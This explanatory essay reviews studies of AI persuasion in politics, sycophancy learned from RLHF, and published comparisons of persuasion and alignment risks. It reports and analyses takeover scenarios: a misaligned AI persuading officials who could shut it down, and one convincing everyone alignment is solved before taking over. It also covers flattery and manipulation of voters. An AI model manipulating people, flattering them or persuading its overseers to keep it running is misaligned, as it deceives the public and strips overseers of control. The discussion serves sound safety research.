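People's choice of candidate may be harder to change than their opinions on tuition fees. Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change it in a study of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Brief chats with an AI moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. As in the British work, much of the effect came from making many factual claims and little from psychological manipulation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This put them on guard, as in Barnes's stricter test, but they had also agreed to sit through the attempt, which few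 voters would do.

Stated preferences can also differ from what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and an email address. A conversation with an AI that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

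How much a version of the AI changed opinions had almost no correlation with how many signatures it produced (0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment). Filling the conversation with information was the best or nearly the best strategy for changing opinions, but the least effective of eight for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who didn't.

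An AI might therefore influence politics by getting sympathetic people to act, without changing anyone's mind. The debater trials are also, for this reason, a poor guide to who would win a contest over turnout or protest.

The results were similar for donations. In the last of the four experiments against human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested written appeals instead of conversations and found that AI-written ones outperformed human-written ones, whether or not they were tailored to the reader. Giving a few pence or an email address involves real but very low stakes, and people may be much harder to persuade when an action would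 mean losing a job or a friendship.

### Accuracy and false beliefs

In the 2025 British experiments, 81% of the 466,769 fact-checked claims by the models were rated accurate. Accuracy fell when the models became more persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

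The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce many claims quickly.

In the 2026 trials, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. This blurs the line between rational persuasion and manipulation, because the AI offers reasons that people could check in principle, but they can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

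AI can also reduce people's false beliefs. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that dialogues with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still present two months later. But in 2026 Costello and other colleagues found that language models can also effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. At least in short exchanges, then, AI persuasion does not inherently favour the truth, so much depends on what operators tell the models to argue.

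### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect fades within about a month. One month after the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the shift GPT-4o had produced remained. In the tuition experiment, the gain in support fell from about 13 points to about 5 after five weeks, and the chatbot's effect lasted no better than the teacher's.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the people who had talked with AI models, debaters and canvassers rate the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Four and a half months after conversations about Save the Children, people who had talked with the AI were no more likely to give generously to a new appeal than those who had talked with a canvasser,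 and neither group showed a detectable effect.

A shift of 1.9 points after most of a year is small, but surprising for a 14-minute chat with a stranger. It suggests that participants had not simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. Still, one conversation does not give anyone control over what a person believes, and lasting influence will require repeated conversations.

### What happens when people lean on AI

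Even without persuading anyone, AI could weaken people's reasoning if they stop practising it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* gives the clearest test so far. In the first of its three experiments, researchers gave 354 people a series of fraction problems. One group could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12, and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. The group that had had access to the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the group that had worked unaided throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

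A design flaw may explain part of that gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment, with 667 people, therefore checked their ability beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the rise in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

Later performance seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had help. People chose how to use the assistant, so the difference might reflect motivation. But the same paper describes a randomised study by Bastani and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Practising with GPT-4 made high school students worse at mathematics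 without it, and a version that tutored them partly removed the harm.

These effects came from about 15 minutes of use on arithmetic. They show that offloading can do harm quickly, but not that the harm builds up over years or spreads to judgements about politics. They are even weaker evidence about offloaded beliefs. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* sets three conditions for these: the person adopts a belief because of what the AI wrote, acts on it, and goes on reasoning and acting in line with it later and in other settings. A study would have to follow people for months to test for all three.

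### Tests in which models persuade other models

Some of the most alarming figures come from experiments without human participants. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models try to change the opinion of another model that played a voter. The models succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time. When they tried to change the simulated voter's choice for or against a proposal, they succeeded between 65% and 94% of the time.

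The results differ from those of the human trials partly because the first test counts any movement in the intended direction as a success, however small. The larger problem is that the simulated voters are chatbots, which are trained to be agreeable and helpful and so tend to give way when someone pushes. Liu and colleagues themselves blame this "compliance-obedience bias". When they trained two models on records of how people with different personalities respond to persuasion, the average shift in opinion fell by 62% in one and 49% in the other. The persuader had not changed, so the test largely measures how easily the simulated voter gives way.

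Simulated voters also don't vary the way real voters do. The previous year's edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), used the same OpenAI model, o4-mini, for every voter and treated the voter's starting opinion as a constant. Real voters have different histories, can leave the conversation, and can ask their families about it afterwards.

The results do matter for a danger separate from the decline of human reasoning. If companies let AI agents negotiate contracts or review one another's work, an agent that gives in to any confident argument is a security problem.

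### Why effects may be small outside experiments

According to the evolutionary argument that Barnes considered, people should be hard for strangers to persuade. Its best-known defender, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought, because they judge what they hear by what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker.

The experiments only partly fit this view. In the 2025 British experiments, facts and evidence changed opinions more than other kinds of appeal, as one would expect of sensible listeners, and most of the change then faded. But people in the 2026 trials hardly responded to whether a persuader's claims were true, and in the petition experiments appeals to emotion also raised the share who signed. On Mercier's account, we would expect people to make mistakes when they know little about a subject and have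 little at stake, as most people do in most British policy debates.

The strongest reason to expect small effects is that people must first agree to talk to the AI. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Meta advertisements that invited people to chat with an AI and offered them a dollar to do so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, fewer than 1% wrote at least two messages. At that rate, an offer to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes.

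They also estimated that gaining a vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional advertising. This comparison assumes that advertisements have only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The 1% was the lowest figure given by any of 12 experts. With the median expert's figure of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per vote. Which method is cheaper therefore depends on real-world effects, about which little is known.

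Sceptics can also point to an earlier review of 49 field experiments, cited by Chen and colleagues, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Voters have already heard most of the arguments by then, and they hear the other side's as well.

Getting people to talk to a chatbot is difficult for campaigns but much less so for the companies that run popular assistants, which would not need to buy attention if they wanted to slant the answers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and cite studies in which such conversations shifted political views.

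There is little evidence that AI persuasion has swung an election. The US midterms of November 2026 came after the trials in which AI outdid expert persuaders, and by then campaigns were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters. But the amount of AI material in a campaign can't be used to work out how many votes it moved, since a candidate who used it and won might have won anyway. A proper test would randomly choose which voters a chatbot contacted, then compare how they voted with how the others did. Each group would need more than 150,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a half-point difference in an evenly split electorate. The lack of evidence counts against very large effects, but a half-point effect could decide a close race without being detected.

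### From measured effects to lasting harm

No published result comes close to Barnes's threshold for highly competent persuasion. In the 2026 trials, 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. But these people changed their minds about only one policy, and they weren't warned that they might be talking to an AI that lies. Trusting an AI over every other source of news, despite such a warning, would be a far bigger step. If the trend in the 2025 experiments holds, larger models alone are unlikely to close the gap, because a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about three points.

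Ideological lock-in depends mainly on the effect of repeated conversations, for which evidence is lacking. If a person has ten conversations with an AI that promotes the same view, and each leaves a 1.9-point shift, theSHIFTS could add up to 19 points, enough to turn a doubter into a supporter. The total would stay below two points if each conversation only renewed the same fading effect. Hackenburg and colleagues identify this as a question for future research. An authoritarian government could easily arrange repeated conversations, and could also block the opposing arguments that tend to cancel persuasion in a free election.

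AI persuasion could concentrate power even with open competition. If every campaign can use the same few AI systems, the companies that build those systems gain leverage over all the campaigns, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A small, lasting effect would be enough for this leverage to matter if it reached most of a population and always pushed the same way.

The fading of persuasive effects matters less if the concern is that persuasion slows responses to other dangers, because an urgent decision may take only a few weeks, and the measured effects are still sizeable well beyond that. Lobbyists on both sides would have the same tools, so the outcome need not favour either. But legislators could end up worse informed if the most effective method is to produce more claims than anyone can check, and more of those claims are false.

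The finding most relevant to bad permanent choices is that people cannot tell a persuader's true claims from its false ones. Delegates to a constitutional convention are in a better position than a survey participant with 14 minutes, because they have months to deliberate and experts to consult, but no experiment has tested people under those conditions.

Moderately competent persuasion remains the more important threshold for all of these dangers, because a companion or trusted assistant has repeated contact with users and their trust, which strangers lack. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users form relationships with them. Researchers could test this directly by giving some people an assistant that leans gently towards one political view and others a neutral one, then comparing their opinions after a year. But this would raise an ethical problem, since they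 would be exposing participants to the influence they were worried about.

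## Where the persuasion problem overlaps with alignment

Persuasion risks and alignment problems overlap only in part, and the size of the overlap affects any ranking of the two. A chatbot that learns to flatter its users is both a persuasion risk and an alignment problem, but one that spreads propaganda on a government's orders is a persuasion risk even if alignment work succeeds.

### Why it is easier to train a model to persuade than to explain

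Suppose a company wants a chatbot to explain blood test results. For each question, the model writes two explanations and a paid rater picks the more convincing one. The rater is the best judge of which one convinced her, and she can answer within minutes. The company then trains the model to write more explanations like the ones raters picked.

At first this probably makes the explanations more accurate, because raters notice contradictions and obvious mistakes. But once the model stops making the mistakes that raters can see, its remaining mistakes don't lower its ratings. If a confident wrong explanation convinces more raters than a hesitant right one, training will favour the wrong one. To correct this, the company would need doctors to check the answers.

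Paying experts to check answers costs far more than paying people to have conversations. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people earning $20 an hour. If a specialist charged $200 an hour and took an hour to check each answer, the same money would buy 500,000 checks, or one for every 60 conversations.

Training a system to persuade is easier than training it to explain correctly, and Barnes calls this difference "a special case of the alignment problem". Developers can reward only what they can measure, and a capable model learns to produce whatever scores well. Here they measure whether the rater is convinced, but they want the answer to be true.

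The gap varies by task. In programming, a computer can test code by running it, which is cheaper than asking a person. Forethought says this is part of the reason coding agents are so good. Lasting persuasion is also harder to train than momentary agreement. Barnes points out that what people say right after a conversation may not be what they really believe, and a company would have to ask them again later to learn whether the change lasted. Feedback collected right after a conversation therefore mostly teaches a model to win immediate agreement.

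### Flattery learned from feedback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but might have caused the problem together, so the ratings' role is unproven.

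Users tend to like flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the paper's experiments, people preferred the flattering AI and trusted it more, even though it made them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can magnify a preference for agreement. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company first trains a "reward model" to predict which answers raters will choose, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In an idealised version, the second stage multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly the training favours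 high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

For example, suppose that before this training, a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. If agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to about 40%, and β = 2 raises it to about 65%. If they score one point lower, the same training cuts agreement to about 8% and 3% respectively. Harder training therefore increases flattery when the reward model scores agreement higher and reduces it when corrections score higher.

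Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they generated more candidate answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

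Human raters may be less to blame for flattery than this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when the user was right. For false moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to a public website who voted on answers, while raters recruited in five countries to capture diverse values chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often. So a company may be able to reduce flattery by changing whom it asks and how.

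Many companies also use AI models as raters, which can introduce the same problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for "social harmony", it wrote a rule rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", though the request hadn't mentioned flattery. The researchers picked 20 sets of criteria that, like this one, seemed likely to encourage flattery, and trained a small model on them. After this training, the model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than it did after training on opposite criteria.

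Developers can also correct for flattery directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. This requires reliably detecting endorsement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only by omission. But *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained to resist users may also stop changing its answer when a user gives it a good reason to.

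### Four kinds of case

Whether alignment work would solve the persuasion problem depends on why an AI system misleads people.

| Case | Example | Would successful alignment work fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion for power | A misaligned AI wins over the officials who could shut it down | Yes |
| Manipulation on request | A political party has an obedient AI frighten voters with invented crimes | No |
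| Misleading by accident | A chatbot trained on ratings tells patients what they hope to hear | Mostly |
| Epistemic misalignment | A trusted forecasting tool gives bad moral advice that nobody can check | Partly |

Alignment work helps least when someone asks an AI to manipulate people, and it may make the problem worse, since an obedient system is a better tool for a propagandist. Developers can train models to refuse such requests, and alignment research can make the refusals more reliable. But refusals don't help if the developer is doing the manipulating, or if someone retrains a downloaded model to remove them. Preventing manipulation in these cases depends more on laws, company policies and the public's defences.

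Alignment work could fix most cases where a chatbot misleads people by accident. But users prefer flattery, so a company that fixes the problem may lose customers to one that doesn't. If a company learns that its chatbot misleads patients and doesn't fix it because it sells well, the chatbot is no longer misleading them by accident. Better training methods won't help unless the company has a reason to use them.

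Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for powerful tools misleading people without anyone noticing. Unlike with ordinary flattery, there may be no expert to consult. Forethought worries more about conceptual research than forecasting, because events eventually show which forecasts were right, while people struggle to tell an idea that clarifies something from one that merely feels satisfying. In one of its examples, a convincing but mistaken theory of consciousness could lead people to hand over the universe to AI systems that aren't conscious, or to mistreat systems that are.

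Forethought notes that this could happen with or without AI systems that seek power. Many alignment researchers study how to supervise AI work that humans can't check, and this research would help. But an AI that obeys its users and doesn't seek power could still be confidently wrong about consciousness. Using other AI systems to judge its answers only shifts the problem to the judges, because errors in the first judge might grow as later systems learn from it.

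Barnes expected most work on either problem to help with the other, and thought that protecting people from manipulative systems would very probably require progress in alignment. This is plausible except when someone asks an AI to manipulate others, and even then it holds to some extent. For example, a browser extension that warns voters about manipulative messages is useful only if its AI honestly reports what it finds.

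### Persuasion as a means of takeover

A misaligned AI that couldn't seize power by force might talk people into giving it power. Barnes thought that once AI systems were superhuman at strategic planning, manipulation would be just one of their tools, and that researchers should then probably focus on the power-seeking itself.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026), a forum post, argues that an AI only slightly more persuasive than the most capable humans could take over a country. It could help many ambitious people seek power and put more effort into those who make progress. Twentieth-century dictators took over states with only human abilities. The head of an AI company might be an easier target. The company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk with a large share of the world's people. An AI that won this person's trust could spread spyware or recruit followers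 among users.

The post responds to a friend of its author, who thought that societies, unlike software, notice new tactics and push back. It argues that an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, and could depend less on luck by backing many people. But dictators are the ones who succeeded, and the post accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. Backing more people also makes it likelier that one of them will reveal who is helping them.

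The post also cites people who developed delusions while using chatbots and damaged their own lives. These cases are serious but are poor evidence that an AI could steer people towards a goal it had chosen. Barnes noted that illness and drugs can make people believe very strange things, but that instilling one particular belief seems much harder.

Persuasion alone may not be enough for a takeover. One commenter asked what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running. Another answered that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the rollout of robots that could do this work, and then take over. In this scenario, persuasion keeps people from intervening until the AI has other means of control.

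An AI might also spread its values without taking control. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* suggests that an AI with unusual values might do better to promote them openly, through writing, videos or everyday conversations with users, than to hide them and rely on a small chance of ruling the world. Such an AI would be easier to notice than one hiding its aims. A list of takeover scenarios would omit this case, but successful alignment work would prevent it, because nobody intended the AI to have those values.

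### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai argues that alignment work might leave part of the persuasion problem unsolved. To train an AI to tell good arguments from merely convincing ones, developers need labeled examples of each. Philosophy has no equivalent of a proof checker to label them, so the only label available is whether an argument convinced someone. Developers would therefore need an account of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, which is the subject of metaphilosophy, and no such account is widely accepted.

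In a 2021 exchange with Rohin Shah, Dai gave an example of the danger. A woman facing an important decision receives a new moral argument from a friend, and a hostile AI may have manipulated the friend into sending it. If her own AI can't tell honest philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade, she must either read the message and risk being manipulated, or refuse to read such messages and stop discussing moral questions with other people.

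Shah replied that her AI would only have to know that there were persuasive counterarguments, not whether anyone had designed the argument to persuade. It could then warn her that the message looked one-sided, or tell her that a different message would have convinced her of the opposite and ask whether she still wanted to read this one. She accepted that this would fail if the argument also convinced the AI and the AI knew of no counterarguments, but she saw no reason to expect that.

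Dai answered that people are also persuaded by bad counterarguments. A capable AI could find a persuasive reply to almost anything, so it would attach the same warning to every message, whether or not the argument was sound. The replies wouldn't be safe for the woman to read either, because they could mislead her just as easily.

This answer shows that she can't use the warning to tell which arguments are right. It could still help by reminding her that being convinced is weak evidence, which might lead her to put off a decision she couldn't reverse. But some decisions can't wait, and a society can't answer its moral questions by always postponing them.

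In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai later wrote that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. Dai lists persuasion among several "non-takeover AI risks" and thinks at least one of them will probably remain unacceptably high without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades.

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, they give about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Their main reason is that humans seem to have some philosophical knowledge even though evolution never selected them for it. The general intelligence that helped humans reproduce also turned out to be useful for philosophy, and the same might happen with AI.

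Bentham's Bulldog also describes two ways to train for philosophical skill. In one, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, which they often can. But if the human graders sometimes mistake eloquence for insight, every later generation may learn to do the same.

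Carl Shulman proposes that developers build several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways. Some might rely more on intuition, for example, and others more on simple theories. Developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to the most accurate, instead of asking philosophers what convinces them.

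This is a better response to Dai because it uses evidence that persuasion can't distort. But it assumes that reasoning that works on checkable questions also works on uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog admits that it might not, since getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Philosophy may also mislead people in ways that tests in other subjects wouldn't reveal. If so, the plan would produce the epistemic misalignment that Forethought fears.

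### How to count the shared scenarios

Barnes recognized that takeovers achieved through persuasion could count as part of either the persuasion problem or the alignment problem. She judged the persuasion problem "as distinct from the alignment problem" to be about ten times smaller, but added that it might be equally reasonable to say that a quarter of alignment-type catastrophe scenarios would have a significant society-wide persuasion component.

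Suppose a catastrophe could happen in 110 equally likely ways. Alignment fails in 100 of them, and persuasion also plays a large part in 25 of those. The other 10 involve persuasion but no alignment failure.

| How to treat the 25 shared scenarios | Alignment | Persuasion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign them all to alignment | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Assign half to each | 87.5 | 22.5 | 3.9 to 1 |
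| Count them on both sides | 100 | 35 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Assign them all to persuasion | 75 | 35 | 2.1 to 1 |

The ratio falls from ten to about two, although the scenarios haven't changed. Two people who agreed about every scenario could still publish estimates that differed fivefold.

A better method is to count the catastrophes each solution would prevent. Solving alignment would prevent all 100 that involve alignment failure. Solving persuasion would prevent the 10 separate ones, plus those of the shared 25 in which the AI had no other route to power. If the AI could have succeeded by hacking in 10 of the shared 25, solving persuasion would prevent the other 15 and the 10 separate ones, so the ratio would be 100 to 25, or 4 to 1. Barnes's figure of a quarter isn't enough to calculate this ratio, because persuasion can play a large part in a takeover without being necessary for it.

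Shah proposed a similar test in the exchange with Dai. A catastrophe counts towards persuasion if solving the persuasion problem, with everything else the same, would have prevented it. Shah thought this test would assign each catastrophe to only one risk, but a takeover that requires both a misaligned AI and a public it has fooled counts towards both, because solving either problem would prevent it. Counting the takeover twice doesn't matter when comparing two solutions, but it makes the total too high if someone adds up the risks.

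The result also depends on what counts as persuasion. Barnes thought that almost all alignment-type catastrophes would involve some deception. If any deception counted as persuasion, nearly all 110 scenarios would involve persuasion, and the two problems would look about equally large. But the obvious way to stop AI systems from deceiving people is to train them to be honest, which is alignment work.

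## The published estimates of how the two risks compare

At least seven people have published a number or an explicit ranking that compares the two dangers: Barnes, Shah, Dai, Kokotajlo, Finnveden, MacAskill and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who gave his odds for several kinds of AI disaster in 2023. Their answers range from near parity to a hundredfold gap in favour of alignment, but no two measure quite the same thing.

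| Who | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2020 | Probability that persuasion tools matter more than alignment | 5% |
| Barnes, 2021 | Size of the persuasion threat, apart from alignment failure, against standard alignment failures | About 10 times smaller |
| Shah, 2021 | Good done by extra alignment work against extra persuasion work | About 100 to 1 |
| Dai, 2021 | Chance of existential catastrophe from misalignment against the chance from AI persuasion | Between 1 to 1 and 5 to 1 |
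| Finnveden, 2023 | Share of the future at stake if human deliberation goes badly without misalignment | 10%, perhaps much more |
| Christiano, 2023 | Chance of AI takeover against the chance of ruining the future in other ways short of mass death | 22% against 15% |
| MacAskill, 2025 | All problems raised by advanced AI except technical alignment and engineered pandemics, against those two | As big or bigger |

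### What each number measures

Barnes estimated a narrow risk, because she excluded every scenario in which alignment fails. She still thought work on persuasion risk could be well worthwhile if the problem proved fairly tractable. If misalignment carried a 10% chance of existential catastrophe and persuasion a 1% chance, removing a twentieth of the persuasion risk would do as much good as removing a two-hundredth of the misalignment risk. Each would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points.

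Kokotajlo put 5% on persuasion tools being "the new Cause X", a name effective altruists use for a problem that may matter more than the ones they already work on. He didn't estimate the ratio of alignment's importance to persuasion's, and his 5% fits several views about it. For example, someone might guess that alignment is ten times more important and be 90% sure that the true ratio lies between 1 and 100. If they split the remaining 10% evenly between ratios below 1 and above 100, they also give persuasion a 5% chance of being more important. Kokotajlo concluded only that somebody should study the question more thoroughly than he had.

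Finnveden considered a broader problem, in which human deliberation goes wrong without misalignment or any other obvious catastrophe. Possible causes include powerful persuasion, technology that lets people commit themselves irreversibly, and an economy in which AI manages everyone's affairs, so that foolish beliefs no longer cost people money and they have less reason to think carefully. He thought it was easy to defend the claim that 10% of the future is at stake, and reasonable to go much higher. The figure measures expected value, so a certain loss of a tenth of the future's potential value counts the same as a 10% chance of losing all of it.

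Christiano's figures look even closer to equal. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 15% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some other way during a period of very fast technological change. His examples were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. Persuasion could contribute to all of these, but so could many other things, and he didn't say how much of the 15% it accounts for. He advised readers not to defer to his numbers, and said his answer to the same question might be 33% one day and 66% the next. One commenter had a similar figure for takeover but was more sceptical about the other disasters because the world is "really robust".

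*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* compares two groups of problems. MacAskill's illustrative list adds eleven areas, such as the welfare of AI systems and the governance of space, to the movement's usual ones. Two concern public reasoning; one is persuasion and epistemic disruption, and the other is AI for better reasoning and coordination. If all eleven mattered equally and together just equalled alignment and pandemics, persuasion would matter an eleventh as much as those two combined. MacAskill says the areas wouldn't get equal weight, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that his claim is compatible with Barnes's tenfold gap.

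He also makes the stronger claim that people who go into the new areas will generally do more good than additional technical safety researchers, though he grants that this may look weak to anyone who thinks takeover very likely. This claim, too, is about the areas as a group, so someone could accept it because of AI-assisted coups while thinking persuasion overrated.

Much of the spread in the table therefore comes from how broadly the writers define their categories. Finnveden and Christiano rate the two risks as nearly equal because they include most of the ways a society could go wrong without a takeover. Barnes finds a larger gap by counting only persuasion, and only in cases where alignment succeeds. Whether they agree is also weak evidence, because they belong to one small community and read one another's work.

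MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed a larger and more varied group and ranked risks by a different standard. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. False information was among the five they expected to cause the most severe harm by 2030. AI systems pursuing unintended goals did not make the top five, though "dangerous capabilities", which did, may partly overlap with that risk.

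This does not show that experts rank epistemic risk above misalignment in the sense that matters here. In the survey, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A stock market crash caused by a fake news report could qualify, even if the economy recovered within two years. The survey also asked only about the years to 2030. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but false information was not one of them.

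### The hundredfold calculation

Shah's and Dai's numbers come from the same exchange. Dai had listed several problems, including persuasion, that might remain even if AI systems did what their users wanted. Shah thought these were plausible and worth attention but less important than alignment, and Dai asked for ballpark figures. Shah said he didn't have any, then made up what he called "some very fake numbers" for persuasion.

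He reasoned that preventing a persuasion catastrophe would take several steps. Someone would have to find solutions, work out how to implement them and get the right people to do so. This seemed especially hard in 2021, when nobody knew what future AI systems would be able to do or when. He then compared the two kinds of work in three respects:

- **Catastrophe ratio.** Misalignment is 100 times likelier than persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe if people concerned with the long-term future do nothing about either.
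- **Targeting ratio.** A piece of alignment work done now is 10 times likelier to address the right problem.
- **Difficulty ratio.** A piece of alignment work is 10 times harder to produce.

The value of extra alignment work, relative to extra persuasion work, is then:

100 × 10 ÷ 10 = 100

A researcher could complete ten persuasion projects in the time one alignment project takes. But each persuasion project is only a tenth as likely to address the problem that eventually arises, so the ten together can be expected to address it as often as the single alignment project. The differences in targeting and difficulty therefore cancel out, and the whole hundredfold gap comes from the catastrophe ratio.

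Dai disputed that ratio, calling 100 "really extreme" and offering 1 to 5 instead. Dai also calculated that, by Shah's figure, if misalignment has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, persuasion has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Shah agreed that this was about right.

Before doing the calculation, Shah wrote that he could imagine it favouring persuasion, but that such a result would probably make him distrust the numbers rather than change his mind. That is reasonable, since someone with other grounds for a belief shouldn't give it up because of three invented figures. But it means the calculation didn't really test his ranking. The figure of 100 is best read as a statement of how strongly he already favoured alignment.

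### When a catastrophe counts towards persuasion

Shah's figure of 1 in 1,000 counts only catastrophes that would not have happened if people had solved AI persuasion and the world had been "otherwise exactly the same". For example, an engineered disease that destroys civilisation would count if AI-written rumours had led people to refuse an effective vaccine.

This is a good definition for deciding what to work on because it measures what a solution would achieve. It also fully counts risk factors, which a list of direct causes would miss. However, "otherwise exactly the same" is ambiguous. If years of AI propaganda have made citizens distrust every institution, solving persuasion early enough would presumably have preserved some trust. Holding the distrust fixed in the comparison leaves out one of the main harms Kokotajlo feared.

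The definition also fits poorly with the catastrophe ratio, which assumes that nobody motivated by the long-term future works on either problem. A researcher choosing a field needs to know how much risk will remain after others have done their work. If that work halves the misalignment risk and barely reduces the persuasion risk, a ratio of 100 falls to about 50.

### The case for one in a thousand

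Shah thought a persuasion catastrophe was speculative and required several things to go wrong. People would have to choose to use AI to be very persuasive, when they might prefer to retire in luxury in small, inward-looking communities. AI would have to be better at persuading people than at defending them, or people would have to decline the defence. The results would then have to be bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe. He gave no odds for these steps, but if, for example, each had a one-in-ten chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand.

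The total is very sensitive to each step. If the chance that people use AI in this way is 90% and the other two steps stay at 10%, the risk rises to 9 in 1,000 and the catastrophe ratio falls from 100 to about 11. It is much harder now than in 2021 to doubt that many people would want to use AI for persuasion, because election campaigns have reportedly had AI systems exchange text messages with voters.

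This chain is only one way things could go wrong. A chatbot that learns flattery from users' ratings becomes persuasive without anyone choosing it, and a constitutional convention can follow bad advice even when no enemy is behind it. The chances of separate routes add up, so a fair estimate has to include them all. Misaligned takeover also requires a chain of events, in which AI systems acquire goals that nobody intended, get through testing and then defeat the people who try to stop them. Shah accepted that the case for alignment failure was "still quite conjunctive", but found it much less speculative.

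Barnes guesses that persuasion might play a significant part in a quarter of alignment-type catastrophes, which makes Shah's figure of 1 in 1,000 look too low by Shah's own definition. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of one in which persuasion plays a significant part is 25 in 1,000. Solving persuasion would need to prevent only one in 25 of those to account for Shah's entire estimate, even without counting catastrophes that happen when alignment succeeds. Shah's figure can be right only if Barnes's guess is far too high, or if a misaligned AI that failed to manipulate people would almost always gain power another way.

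### Ten to three hundred other risks

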